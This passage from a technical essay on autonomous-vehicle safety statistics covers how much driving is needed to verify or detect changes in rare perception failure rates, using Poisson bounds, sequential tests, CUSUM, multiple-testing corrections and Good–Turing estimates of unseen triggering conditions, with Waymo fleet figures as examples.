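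Standard scores may not reveal such omissions. In *DetZero*, a detector scored 78.9 for pedestrians when trained on 10% human and 90% automatic labels, and 77.5 when trained on human labels alone. The higher score was partly due to fewer false detections, but the automatic labels contained fewer distant pedestrians.

Waymo says that the Critic keeps its driving system, the Driver, from "grading its own homework", but also that both derive from one foundation model. Their common origin makes shared blind spots more likely, and Waymo has not published a measurement of them. The Critic can still find many errors, because it has a different task and doesn't have to decide in real time.

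Research outside driving suggests how to direct the search for shared errors. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) describes a detector that uses signals from inside two models to rank the claims they agree on by how suspicious they are. Between 31% and 48% of the claims in the top 10% were false, depending on the dataset, compared with 5% to 18% of claims reviewed at random. A similar ranking might help a developer find shared perception errors, but only people who examine the raw recordings without either model's boxes could confirm them. Finding pedestrians who are invisible in those recordings requires outside evidence, such as footage from a roadside camera.

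### Testing an indicator against later harm

A confirmed perception error is not itself harm. *From Lagging to Leading* (Li, Shahane and colleagues, 2026) cites two requirements for using near-crashes in place of crashes. Near-crashes and crashes should have similar causes, and their frequencies should be strongly correlated.

To test whether late detections are a useful indicator, a developer could measure how often they occur in each software version and district over three months, then count collisions and near misses over the next three. The analysis would have to account for mileage, traffic, speed and weather, and the developer should fix all the definitions in advance. Serious crashes are too rare for this test, so minor ones would have to stand in for them. Koopman warns in *Leading and Lagging Metrics (Metrics Episode 6)* that the known ratio of minor to severe crashes comes from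 human drivers and may not hold for automated vehicles.

The best evidence concerns human drivers. Road-safety researchers have counted conflicts between road users for decades, and *Smartphone-based Hard-braking Event Detection at Scale for Road Safety Services* (2022) concludes that the literature generally supports using hard braking as a substitute measure for crashes. Li and colleagues, most of them at Google, compared hard braking with ten years of police-reported crashes on about 166,000 road segments in California and Virginia. Segments with more hard braking had more crashes, even after the researchers accounted for factors such as road type and ramps.

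The relationship was much stronger in Virginia than in California. If the model uses natural logarithms, doubling the hard-braking rate goes with a 17% higher crash rate in Virginia but only 1.4% in California. A threshold derived from Virginia's data would be badly wrong in California. The braking data were newer than the crash data, so the study shows that dangerous roads have more of both, not that braking increases before crashes do. The study also compares roads, whereas a developer usually wants to compare software versions, and a version that detects fewer pedestrians may brake hard less often.

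The evidence for perception measures comes from simulation. *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (Liao, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports correlations with simulated collision rates of 0.70 for mean average precision and 0.81 for the nuScenes Detection Score, which also counts errors in properties such as position. Adding a measure of whether the predicted box covers the side of the object that faces the car raised the correlation to 0.93. *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving* (2023) also found strong correlations between detection scores and simulated driving, but with only one planner, and another might react differently to the same errors.

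Results are worse for end-to-end models, which developers often evaluate by measuring how far the model's output departs from what a human driver did. *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2018) found that two models with identical errors could drive very differently. *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar, 2025) tested more varied routes and found an even weaker relationship between these errors and driving performance. Giving more weight to errors where the model was uncertain improved the correlation by over 13%.

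None of these studies connects a perception indicator to real crashes of automated vehicles. Simpson, a safety researcher at TRL, attributed this to a lack of data and urged developers to start recording candidate indicators so that researchers could eventually test them.

### When the indicator becomes a target

Simpson also wanted indicators that companies can't manipulate and that don't encourage bad driving. But an indicator can become less useful even without manipulation. Suppose a team that has to reduce the 300 confirmed errors in the sampling example retrains perception on the flagged recordings. Confirmed errors fall to 100, but the 2,000 unflagged errors remain. The indicator improves by 67%, while total errors fall by only 9%, from 2,300 to 2,100. The triggers now catch about 5% of errors instead of 13%, so the indicator is also a poorer guide to the unflagged errors.

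Automated training can have the same effect. Waymo uses the Critic to find poor driving on the road, help train the Driver through rewards and penalties in simulation, and verify fixes. This training discourages errors that the Critic detects but may leave others untouched. Waymo also relies on expert judgement and a separate safety review before release, which reduces the risk.

A developer can guard against this by keeping some measurements out of training. One team could estimate the error rate from random samples of driving time and share only the rate, not the recordings, with the team that improves perception. The withheld recordings may contain the rare errors that the second team needs to fix, so the developer could release them after each estimate and draw a new sample for the next one.

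## How much driving it takes to detect a rare or changing failure rate

Repeated sampling gives a developer one error rate for each period or software version. These rates will differ even if perception hasn't changed, because small counts vary by chance. The rarer a failure is, the more driving it takes to tell a real change in its rate from chance, and the most dangerous perception failures should also be the rarest.

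### The Poisson model and the rule of three

Suppose a fleet misses pedestrians at a constant rate of *λ* per encounter, and each miss is independent of the others. The expected number of misses in *n* encounters is then *λn*. The probability of exactly *k* misses follows the Poisson distribution:

*P*(*k*) = e^(−*λn*) (*λn*)ᵏ / *k*!

If the expected number of misses is one, there is a 37% chance of none, a 37% chance of one, and a 26% chance of two or more.

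A record without any misses still limits how high the rate can plausibly be. For *k* = 0, the formula reduces to e^(−*λn*), which shrinks as the rate rises. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

e^(−*λn*) = 0.05, so *λ* = ln 20 / *n* ≈ 3/*n*.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. It means that a clean record would have been unlikely if the rate were higher than 3/*n*, not that the rate has a 95% probability of being below 3/*n*.

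Waymo's crash data show how much the bound depends on miles driven. Through June 2026, its cars had no crashes involving serious injury or worse in Los Angeles or Atlanta, so the company lists a 100% reduction for both cities. In Los Angeles, the cars had driven 67.1 million miles, which gives an upper bound of 0.045 such crashes per million miles, well below the human benchmark of 0.15. In Atlanta, they had driven 8.6 million miles, which gives an upper bound of 0.35, above the human benchmark of 0.22. The Atlanta record alone therefore can't rule out that the cars have such crashes more often than human drivers do.

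### Testing the pedestrian budget

The illustrative budget allows one sustained miss per million encounters and assumes one encounter every 10 miles. By the rule of three, verifying that limit takes 3 million encounters (30 million miles) without a sustained miss. A test that tolerates one miss needs 4.7 million encounters, and one that tolerates two needs 6.3 million. The developer has to choose which test to use in advance, because extending a test after each miss raises the chance of passing a system that exceeds the limit.

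A system that exactly met the limit would average three sustained misses over the 30-million-mile test and would have only a 5% chance of passing, which requires having none. To have an 80% chance of passing, a system would need a rate of sustained misses about one-thirteenth of the limit.

The test also assumes that the developer finds every miss. In the sampling example from the previous section, the triggers caught 13% of errors. If they caught the same share of sustained misses, a log with no detected misses would have to cover nearly eight times the distance, about 230 million miles, to support the same bound.

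Testing a single sensor channel takes much less driving. The budget allows each of two independent channels to miss one pedestrian in 1,000, so 3,000 encounters without a miss, or 30,000 miles, are enough. This is a thousandth of the distance needed to test the whole system, but it doesn't show that the channels are independent. If both channels miss the same people, the system could miss one pedestrian in 1,000, a thousand times what the budget allows, even though each channel passed its test.

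Ruling out even a weak dependence takes much more driving. A correlation of 0.01 would produce 11 joint misses per million encounters. To exclude that rate, the developer would need about 270,000 encounters without a joint miss, or 2.7 million miles, and a reference that can reveal pedestrians whom both channels missed. Verifying the joint limit itself would still take 30 million miles.

The short test may also sample too few driving conditions. A fleet that drives 4 million miles a week covers 30,000 miles in about 76 minutes, so if all the cars took part at once, the whole test might take place on one dry afternoon.

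### Detecting that a rate has doubled

An SPI should also show when perception gets worse. Suppose the old failure rate predicts ten events in the next period. The count will reach 16 or more by chance in 4.9% of such periods, so a developer who sets the alarm at 16 keeps the false-alarm rate below 5%. If the true rate has doubled, the expected count is 20, and the probability that the alarm goes off, called the test's power, is 84%. With nine events expected at the old rate, the alarm has to be set at 15 and the power is 79%. Catching a doubled rate with about 80% power therefore takes enough driving to expect roughly ten events at the old rate.

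Smaller changes take far more data. The square root of a Poisson count has a standard deviation of about one half, whatever its mean. For a rate that has risen by a factor of *r*, this gives

expected events at the old rate ≈ 1.55 / (√*r* − 1)²,

where 1.55 reflects the 5% false-alarm rate and 80% power. Catching a tripled rate takes about three expected events, a 50% increase takes 31, and a 20% increase takes 170.

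These figures treat the old rate as known. If the developer estimated it from a period as long as the new one, the new period must be about twice as long as they indicate. If the old period was ten times as long as the new one, the new one needs only 10% more driving. Waymo makes the same point with 34 airbag crashes in 71.1 million miles of its own driving. Once the human comparison group has driven more than 100 million miles, more human miles barely narrow the confidence interval, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the 34 crashes.

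### What a 2026 fleet can detect

In June 2026, Waymo (2026) reported that its cars were driving more than 4 million miles a week. This fits the growth in its running total, from 220.6 million miles in its March figures to 271.3 million three months later, or 3.9 million a week. The forecasting service FutureSearch predicts about 6 million miles a week by late November. The fleet then had 4,488 driverless vehicles, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). The table uses Waymo's figure of 4 million. At 6 million, every time in it would be a third shorter.

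| Old rate: one event per | Event-free miles to verify the rate | Time | Miles to detect a doubling | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 miles | 30,000 | 1.3 hours | 100,000 | 4 hours |
| 100,000 miles | 300,000 | 13 hours | 1 million | 2 days |
| 1 million miles | 3 million | 5 days | 10 million | 2.5 weeks |
| 10 million miles | 30 million | 7.5 weeks | 100 million | 25 weeks |
| 100 million miles | 300 million | 75 weeks | 1 billion | 4.8 years |

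Three of these rows correspond to the pedestrian budget. The limit is one miss per 10,000 miles for a single channel and one per 10 million miles for sustained misses, and the tolerated rate of collisions with unseen pedestrians is one per 100 million miles. A fleet of this size can monitor a single channel almost daily, but it needs about half a year to detect a doubling in sustained misses and nearly five years to detect a doubling in collisions.

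Less serious crashes are frequent enough to monitor directly. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports an independent study that found 1.28 crashes per million miles over roughly 50 million miles. At that rate, a fleet would have on average about ten crashes in 8 million miles, or two weeks of driving. But crashes have many causes, so the overall rate might not change noticeably if the perception system missed twice as many pedestrians.

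Smaller companies drive far fewer miles. Zoox's test cars in California cover about 1.2 million miles a year, and at that pace it would take more than 80 years to detect a doubling in sustained misses.

If the collision rate doubled and the developer waited for the collision count to prove it, the fleet would hit about 20 unseen pedestrians before the test had enough data. Koopman and Wagner (2020) argue in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* that developers should not wait for multiple fatal crashes before acting, and should respond to every incident, including near misses. If near misses are much more common than crashes, a developer who corrects the causes of near misses can gain confidence faster than losses occur.

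### The 2016 calculation in hindsight

The best-known calculation is in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock. It concluded that autonomous vehicles would have to drive hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate their reliability in terms of deaths and injuries. Existing fleets would have needed tens or hundreds of years to drive that far. At the time, no developer had logged more than about 1.3 million autonomous miles.

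Under the rule of three, as *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* explains, a fleet must drive 275 million miles without a death (3 divided by 1.09 × 10⁻⁸) to show with 95% confidence that it causes at most 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Measuring the same rate to within 20% requires about 96 deaths, and therefore 8.8 billion miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 400 years to drive that far. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers, one contributor accepted the arithmetic but asked why the fleet should have only 100 cars. With 100,000 cars each driving an hour a day on 250 days a year, the 8.8 billion miles would take 14 years.

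Fleet growth has made part of the 2016 argument out of date. Waymo's cars now drive 1.3 million miles in just over two days, and their total passed 275 million miles in early July 2026. But at 4 million miles a week, 8.8 billion miles would still take 42 years, and the 275-million-mile test also requires that nobody died and that one unchanged system drove the whole distance. Waymo says it still has too few miles for a statistically significant comparison of fatal crashes. Kalra and Paddock's main conclusion, that test driving alone can't provide enough evidence before release, still holds for a new company or a new software version.

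### Checking the data continuously

The calculations so far assume that the developer fixes the amount of driving in advance and checks the result once. In practice, analysts check every week. If they run a separate 5% test on each week's data for a year, the chance of at least one false alarm is 93%. Sequential methods allow repeated checks without this increase in false alarms.

The sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, compares two possible rates as data arrive. For an old rate *λ*₀ and a doubled rate, the log-likelihood ratio after *k* events in *n* miles is

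*L* = *k* ln 2 − *λ*₀*n*.

*L* rises by 0.69 with each event and falls by 1 over each stretch of driving in which one event is expected at the old rate. For a 5% false-alarm rate and 80% power, the test stops with an alarm when *L* reaches ln(0.80/0.05) = 2.77, or with an all-clear when *L* falls to ln(0.20/0.95) = −1.56.

If the old rate of sustained misses is one per 10 million miles, the test gives an all-clear after 15.6 million miles without a miss and raises an alarm if five misses occur within 6.9 million miles. On average, it needs about half as much driving as a fixed-length test with the same error rates. An all-clear means only that the old rate explains the data better than a doubled rate, and it doesn't rule out a later change.

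CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, keeps running and looks for a change at an unknown time. E. S. Page introduced it in 1954. For weekly counts, the update rule is

*S*(new) = max(0, *S*(old) + events − *c*),

with an alarm when *S* exceeds a threshold *h*. The constant *c* lies between the old and the worse weekly count. To detect a change from *μ*₀ to *μ*₁ events per week, the best choice is (*μ*₁ − *μ*₀) / ln(*μ*₁/*μ*₀). Because *S* never falls below zero, a long run of good weeks can't build up credit that hides a later decline.

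Consider a fleet that averages one confirmed late detection of a pedestrian per million miles. At 4 million miles a week, it should have four a week, and eight if the rate doubles. The constant *c* is then 4 / ln 2, or about 5.8. A threshold of 6.7 guarantees an average of at least 100 weeks between false alarms. In this invented record, a software update doubles the rate from week 5:

| Week | Late detections | Events − 5.8 | *S* |
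|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | −2.8 | 0 |
| 2 | 5 | −0.8 | 0 |
| 3 | 4 | −1.8 | 0 |
| 4 | 6 | +0.2 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 7 | +1.2 | 1.4 |
| 6 | 8 | +2.2 | 3.6 |
| 7 | 8 | +2.2 | 5.8 |
| 8 | 7 | +1.2 | 7.0 (alarm) |

The alarm comes in the fourth week after the update. A separate 5% test on each week would have needed nine events in one week, so it would not have raised an alarm in any of them. When the rate doubles, the alarm takes between three and four weeks on average, during which the fleet has about 30 late detections instead of 15. Sustained misses are ten times rarer, so with the same guarantee against false alarms, the average delay would be roughly 30 weeks.

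A confidence sequence answers a different question, namely how high or low the rate could be at any moment. It is a series of intervals, one for each point in time, and with 95% probability all of them contain the true rate. One version for the pedestrian budget calculates, for each candidate rate *λ* per million encounters,

*M*(*λ*) = *k*! e^(*λn*) / (*λ*ᵏ (1 + *n*)ᵏ⁺¹),

after *k* misses in *n* million encounters. Each new encounter or miss updates *M*, and the interval contains every rate for which *M* is below 20. If a rate is the true one, its *M* has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, however often the developer looks.

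With no misses, the upper end of the interval falls to one per million after about 4.7 million encounters, compared with 3 million under the rule of three. Being able to check at any time therefore requires almost 60% more driving, 47 million miles instead of 30 million. In return, a miss doesn't invalidate the test. With one miss, the developer continues, and the upper end falls to one per million after about 7.2 million encounters.

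### Detecting harmful drift without labels

All these methods require someone to confirm errors before counting them. Drift detection tries to give an earlier warning by looking for changes in the data that perception receives. A detector that compares new camera images with the training images will raise an alarm for the first snow of the winter, a new bus design and a city's Christmas lights, although these changes are harmful only if they cause more errors.

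Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022), in *Tracking the Risk of a Deployed Model and Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, use confidence sequences to ignore harmless changes and raise an alarm only when the error rate has risen by more than a chosen tolerance. Their method needs labels to measure that rate. Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024) removed this requirement in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* by training a second model to estimate the first model's errors and using its estimates in place of the true errors. In their experiments, the method had high power and kept false alarms under control for several kinds of shift, including changes over time and between regions.

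The second model is the weak point because drift can affect its predictions too. For example, TRIM, the monitor of a detector's internal activations described earlier, flagged 79% of all test frames at the setting that flagged 95% of frames with a miss and 76% of the rest. If the share of frames with a miss doubled from 15% to 30%, it would still flag only 82%.

A fleet could detect that small increase with about 1,300 independent frames. But the same increase would appear if perception stayed the same and the share of frames without a miss that were flagged rose from 76% to just over 79%, perhaps because of rain. Collecting more frames would make the increase more certain but wouldn't reveal its cause. To find the cause, the developer has to label random samples of frames from before and after the change. Drift detectors are therefore useful for deciding when to label a new sample, but they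 can't replace the labeling.

### Software updates restart the count

The Poisson model assumes a constant rate, but a new perception network may change it. If a developer with Waymo's mileage updated perception every four weeks, each version would drive about 16 million miles. Even if a version had no sustained misses, the upper bound on its miss rate would be 1.9 per million encounters, almost twice the limit. The developer would replace each version before it had driven enough to show that its rate was within the limit.

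Koopman and Wagner observe that repeating a full road-testing campaign before each update would probably be unaffordable. They propose releasing a system once testing and sound engineering give a reasonable expectation that it is safe, then using SPIs to reduce the remaining uncertainty. The early weeks after an update are therefore especially important, but the developer also has the least data during that time.

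Waymo's crash statistics combine miles from all software versions because separating them would reduce statistical power. Waymo notes that recent driving makes up a growing share of the total. The second quarter of 2026 alone accounts for 19%. Bryan Reimer of MIT, interviewed in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026), warns that constant changes to the software and vehicles make it hard to draw definitive conclusions from the older miles. Both positions are reasonable because they concern different questions. Combined data can show how the fleet as a whole has affected road safety, but not whether last week's update broke something. Waymo relies on a separate release process for the second question.

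As a compromise, Bayesian methods can count old miles for less than new ones. Suppose the previous version drove 40 million miles without a sustained miss and engineers think half of this evidence carries over. The new version then starts with 20 million effective miles and needs only 10 million of its own to reach 30 million. With a uniform prior and no sustained misses, the 95% bound is again 3 divided by the effective exposure.

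How much credit to give the earlier version's driving is a matter of judgement. With full credit, the new version would meet the target before it had driven at all. Half credit may be reasonable if engineers changed only the radar's timing, but far too much if they retrained the camera network. A developer can make the choice less arbitrary by checking how well the performance of past versions predicted that of their successors.

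A hierarchical model treats the failure rates of successive versions as related and estimates from past releases how much they usually vary. Suppose earlier versions averaged one sustained miss per 10 million miles, and their variation justifies giving this average the weight of 20 million miles, or two misses. If a new version has one miss in its first 4 million miles, its raw rate is 2.5 per 10 million, but the model's estimate is (2 + 1) / (20 + 4) per million miles, or 1.25 per 10 million. This prevents overreaction to a single event but also slows the response to an update that really is much worse than its predecessors. An SPI meant to catch bad updates should therefore also compare the new version's own record with the threshold.

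Verifying that an update fixed a known problem has the same difficulty. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that Waymo's cars entered closed freeway lanes at least eight times between 1 October and 6 November 2026, when the company updated the software. That is about one event every 4.6 days. By the rule of three, showing that the update had at least halved the rate would have taken 28 days of similar driving without an event. According to Wilkins, three more cars entered closed lanes within days of the update.

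The exact date of such an event determines which software version it counts against. Sataua, citing the California DMV, dates an incident with three cars in a single closure to 5 November, the day before the update. If the two accounts describe the same incident, it is evidence about the old software, not the fix.

### Changes in routes and weather

A failure rate can also change because the cars drive in different places. Phoenix accounted for 37% of Waymo's miles through March 2026 but 23% of those in the following three months, as Waymo's driving in other cities grew faster. Waymo's rate of crashes with any reported injury ranges from 0.52 per million miles in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles. If each city's rate stayed the same, this shift in mileage would raise the overall rate by about 4%. That is too small to be mistaken for a doubling, but it would matter to a developer trying to detect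 a 20% change.

Larger shifts in where the cars drive can happen suddenly. In November 2026, after California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, the company paused driverless freeway rides in all its markets, according to Sataua. Cars on city streets meet more pedestrians per mile than cars on freeways, so an SPI for missed pedestrians has to count misses per encounter to be comparable before and after such a change.

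Which miles should count as exposure depends on the indicator. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California are now driven without a passenger. The perception system also runs on empty trips, so those miles count for an SPI on missed pedestrians. They shouldn't count for an SPI based on passengers' complaints about sudden braking, because those trips have no passengers who could complain.

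The most direct way to remove the effects of routes and weather is a matched comparison. The developer installs the new version in a random half of the fleet and runs both versions on the same streets in the same weeks. If the versions are equally good, each event is equally likely to come from either half, and the probability that at least eight of nine events would come from the cars with the new version is about 2%.

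Matching takes more driving because both rates are uncertain. For an event that occurs once per million miles, detecting a doubling would take about 18 million miles with each version, or nine weeks for a fleet with Waymo's mileage, compared with 2.5 weeks if the old rate were known. The developer can also run both versions on the same recordings. This matches the conditions exactly, but it reveals errors only in situations that the fleet recorded and kept.

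### Events that come in clusters

The Poisson model also assumes that events are independent. When three cars enter the same closed lane, the log contains three events with one cause. Missed pedestrians can cluster in the same way if cars from the fleet pass a poorly lit bus stop every few minutes.

Suppose every cause produces three events, and the old rate predicts ten events per period, or about 3.3 causes. The alarm at 16 events then goes off whenever at least six causes occur in the same period. The false-alarm rate rises from 5% to 12%, and the power to detect a doubling falls from 84% to 65%. Counting each cause once makes the model valid again, but it leaves a third as many data points, so the test takes three times as much driving.

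Grouping events by cause requires judgement. Two misses at the same bus stop on the same night probably belong together. Two misses in different cities after the same update are harder to classify, because they have a common cause in the software but also show that the problem is widespread. A developer can analyse the data with the events grouped and ungrouped, and should be suspicious of a conclusion that depends on the grouping.

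### Testing 200 indicators at once

A large safety case may have hundreds of SPIs. If a developer tests 200 of them at the 5% level and nothing has changed, about ten will raise a false alarm in each round. If each alarm takes ten days to analyze, as in the earlier backlog example, one round creates about 100 days of work.

The strictest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. Each indicator then gets a false-alarm rate of 0.025%, and the chance of any false alarm in a round is at most 5%. But an indicator with ten expected events needs 24 events instead of 16 to raise an alarm, and its power to detect a doubled rate falls from 84% to 21%. Restoring the power would take about 27 expected events, which means nearly three times as much driving.

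The less strict Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of alarms that are false, instead of trying to prevent every false alarm. The developer calculates a p-value for each indicator, meaning the probability of a result at least this bad if nothing had changed, and sorts the values from smallest to largest. With 200 indicators and a 10% limit, the threshold is 0.0005 for the smallest p-value and rises by 0.0005 with each rank, reaching 0.005 for the tenth. The developer finds the last p-value that is within its threshold and raises an alarm for that indicator and all those before it. The procedure becomes more sensitive when an update worsens many indicators at once, which suits a perception network whose errors affect several SPIs.

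The standard version of the procedure assumes that the indicators are independent or tend to rise and fall together. Perception indicators usually meet this condition, but some can move in opposite directions. For example, a less sensitive detector produces fewer false detections but misses more objects.

A developer can also keep the 5% level for a first screening and retest only the flagged indicators on the next period's data. On average, 0.5 of the ten false alarms would be flagged again. The retest adds a delay of one period, which is hours for camera misses that happen every few thousand miles but would be another 25 weeks for sustained misses.

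## Whether field feedback can find unknown triggering conditions

An SPI for missed pedestrians counts failures that engineers defined in advance. Field data can also reveal triggering conditions that nobody had thought of, such as the first section's example of a person lying on the ground. Whether it does depends on how often new conditions arise and whether anyone notices them. A developer can estimate the rate of new conditions from those it has already found, but the estimate omits every condition that leaves no trace in the data.

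### Counting surprises

Koopman calls a field event a surprise if it reveals a condition or requirement that the designers had not identified, and he recommends tracking how often surprises occur. The idea comes from software reliability growth modelling, which software engineers have used for decades to decide when to stop testing. They test a program, fix the bugs and test again. If they find fewer new bugs each week, they can fit a curve to the counts to predict how many more they would find.

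A failure counts as a surprise when it exposes a gap in what the developers thought the system had to handle. Koopman's *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* describes an early perception system that had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing. Its training data had apparently included neither rain nor construction zones. A system with one such gap probably has others. If a car brakes for a shadow because of a programming mistake, that is an ordinary bug rather than a surprise, since the requirement was right and the software failed to meet it.

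Disengagement counts include both known problems and surprises. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) fitted growth models to 51 months of Waymo's disengagements and improved the forecasts by correcting for the models' past errors. But bug fixes could reduce the disengagement rate while surprises kept arriving as often as before. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) argues that the best growth model can't be chosen in advance, because too little is known about how these vehicles learn.

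### The Good–Turing estimate

Suppose a fleet records 400 surprises in 10 million miles, or 40 per million. Analysts sort them into 120 kinds, 60 of which appeared only once. The developer wants to know how many future surprises will be of a new kind.

In 1953, I. J. Good published a method, based on an idea of Alan Turing's, for estimating how likely the next observation is to be of a new kind. It counts the observations whose kind appears only once in the record. Of the 400 surprises, 60 meet that description, so 15% would have been new to someone who had seen all the others. If surprises keep occurring in the same pattern, the next one also has about a 15% chance of being of a new kind. At 40 surprises per million miles, that is about six of a new kind per million miles.

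The same result follows from the Poisson model in the previous section. Let kind *i* arise at a rate of *λᵢ* per million miles. After *T* million miles,

expected number of kinds that appeared once = Σ *λᵢT* e^(−*λᵢT*)

expected rate of surprises of unseen kinds = Σ *λᵢ* e^(−*λᵢT*).

The second sum is the first divided by *T*. If *f*₁ is the number of kinds that appeared once, the estimated rate is *f*₁/*T* = 60/10 = 6 per million miles. The derivation doesn't assume anything about how common the various kinds are. *Robust estimation of microbial diversity in theory and in practice* (2013) points out this strength for the same estimate in biology.

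The uncertainty depends partly on *f*₂, the number of kinds that appeared twice. If *f*₂ is 20, the standard error is about √(*f*₁ + 2*f*₂)/*T*, or 1 per million miles, so the rate is probably between four and eight per million miles.

The same counts give a rough minimum for the number of unseen kinds. *STADS* (2018), which applies ecologists' methods for counting species to software testing, uses Chao's estimator for this:

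unseen kinds ≈ *f*₁² / (2*f*₂) = 60² / 40 = 90.

If 90 unseen kinds together cause six surprises per million miles, each arises about once in 15 million miles.

### Where the assumptions fail

The estimate applies to the next miles only if they resemble the earlier ones. A fleet that moves from Phoenix to a city with snow will meet new conditions much faster. *STADS* gives a similar example from software testing. Ten minutes into a test, the estimate predicted that the test would cover 71.7% of a program's statements after 15 minutes. It actually covered 83.3%, because the testing tool had changed how it generated inputs.

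The share of surprises counted as new can range from almost none, if analysts use one category for "unusual pedestrian", to nearly all, if they give every costume its own category. A practical rule is to put two surprises in the same category if one fix handles both, which engineers can check by replaying the recordings with the fix applied.

Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues (2025) show in *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions* that the amount of driving data needed depends heavily on how finely the scenarios are sorted. They took 9,841 motorway scenarios recorded by drone and sorted them by how the vehicles moved. They then calculated how many scenarios a dataset needs for 95% confidence that it contains every known category, plus an unknown one that makes up one in 1,000 scenarios. The answer was 3,853 scenarios with 64 categories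 and 35,773 with 253, so the recordings were sufficient for the coarser scheme but far too few for the finer one.

Finding an unknown category that makes up one in 100,000 scenarios took about 300,000 scenarios under either scheme, as the rule of three predicts. Because Roßberg and colleagues had balanced the data to make lane changes as common as staying in lane, their frequencies do not match those of real traffic. Their categories also describe only movement, so they would not reveal an unfamiliar posture or vehicle shape.

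A single example of a condition may also be too few to train a network on it. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) therefore measures the share of use that falls in conditions with fewer than a chosen number of examples. In data from wearable motion sensors, sorted into narrow conditions, about 95% of use fell in conditions with fewer than five examples. However, the paper calculates this share from the observed frequencies, which give unseen conditions a probability of zero, so it isn't a true Good–Turing estimate.

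**Complete detection.** If the fleet notices a random half of all surprises, the true rate of surprises of unrecorded kinds is twice the estimate, or 12 per million miles. A developer who knows what share the fleet notices can correct for the missed surprises, but not for kinds that the fleet never notices. *STADS* compares this to a fishing net, which provides no information about fish smaller than its mesh.

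Repairs can also distort the estimate. If engineers fix each condition after its first appearance and the cars then handle it without an alarm, each condition is recorded only once and the formula gives 100%. To avoid this, the developer has to keep counting encounters with a condition after fixing it.

Clusters have the opposite effect. Suppose each of 20 kinds has three records because three cars drove past the same incident. Counting each incident once leaves 360 surprises and raises the number of kinds that appeared once to 80. The rate of new kinds then rises from six to eight per million miles.

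### The heavy-tail argument

Fixing all 120 known kinds would reduce surprises from 40 to six per million miles. Further progress depends on how many unseen kinds cause the remaining six. The table compares two illustrative cases in which engineers fix each new kind perfectly as soon as it appears:

| | 90 unseen kinds, each once per 15 million miles | 9,000 unseen kinds, each once per 1.5 billion miles |
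|---|---|---|
| Surprises per million miles now | 6 | 6 |
| After 10 million more miles | 3.1 | 6.0 |
| After 100 million more miles | 0.01 | 5.6 |
| Kinds fixed in those 100 million miles | 90 | 580 |

In the second case, engineers fix 580 kinds of surprise and the surprise rate falls by only 6%. This is a heavy tail, in which many conditions are each too rare to recur but together account for much of the risk. In *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), Koopman warned that such a tail could keep developers from reaching acceptable safety through driving, failing and fixing alone. Koopman and Wagner add that finding enough of the unknown hazards might be too expensive, even when all the evidence on known hazards looks good.

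The first 10 million miles can't rule out the second case, because Chao's estimate of 90 is only a lower bound. The next 10 million would better distinguish the two cases, since the rate should fall by half in the first and hardly at all in the second.

A growth model can use that trend. JHP's *Partnerspezifischer Schlussbericht* (2025), from a German reliability consultancy, describes a method that compares each scenario from a measurement campaign with a database and records when a new one appears. It then fits the Crow–AMSAA model, in which the number of kinds found after *t* miles is

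*N*(*t*) = *a* *t*ᵇ, so the current rate of new kinds is *b* × *N*/*t*.

JHP reports no estimated rates. For the 120 kinds in 10 million miles, *b* = 0.5 would give a rate of 0.5 × 12, again six per million miles. The rate would then fall in inverse proportion to the square root of the distance, so reducing it to 0.6 would take a total of 1 billion miles, or nearly five years for a fleet that drives 4 million miles a week.

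Simulated driving shows a similar concentration in common scenarios. *Tree-Based Scenario Classification* (2023) sorted 113,767 road segments from simulated drives. In one classification, 15 classes contained three quarters of the segments, and another 160 contained the rest. In the most detailed classification, 3,702 classes never occurred. These counts show that many combinations are rare, but not how much risk they carry on real roads.

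The table is pessimistic in one respect, because a fix may help with more than one kind of triggering condition. A network retrained on yellow raincoats may also recognise yellow dresses. If each fix removed ten related kinds, the second case would improve much faster. Developers can check for this by testing a fix on related scenes kept out of training.

### What traces a condition leaves

Engineers can fix a condition only if it comes to their attention. The table sorts conditions by the first trace they leave:

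| Trace | Example | Indicator that would catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Low confidence or flicker | A new type of rental scooter alternates between pedestrian and cyclist | Class changes per hour of tracking |
| Disagreement between channels | The camera misses people in yellow raincoats, but the lidar tracks them | Share of lidar pedestrians without a camera match |
| Odd driving | Cracks in the road look like an obstacle, and the car brakes hard | Hard braking with no obstacle in the reconstructed scene |
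| A report from outside | The car mistakes a road worker's hand-held stop sign for a fixed one, stops and then drives on | Complaints and police notices per million miles |
| Nothing before a crash | Every channel misses a person lying in the road | Collisions, especially those without an earlier SPI violation |

A car may recognise a worker, a pole and a stop sign with high confidence, and its sensors may agree. Only the combination of the three is unfamiliar, so the first evidence of a problem may be a complaint from the worker. The stop sign example is adapted from Koopman's discussion of edge cases.

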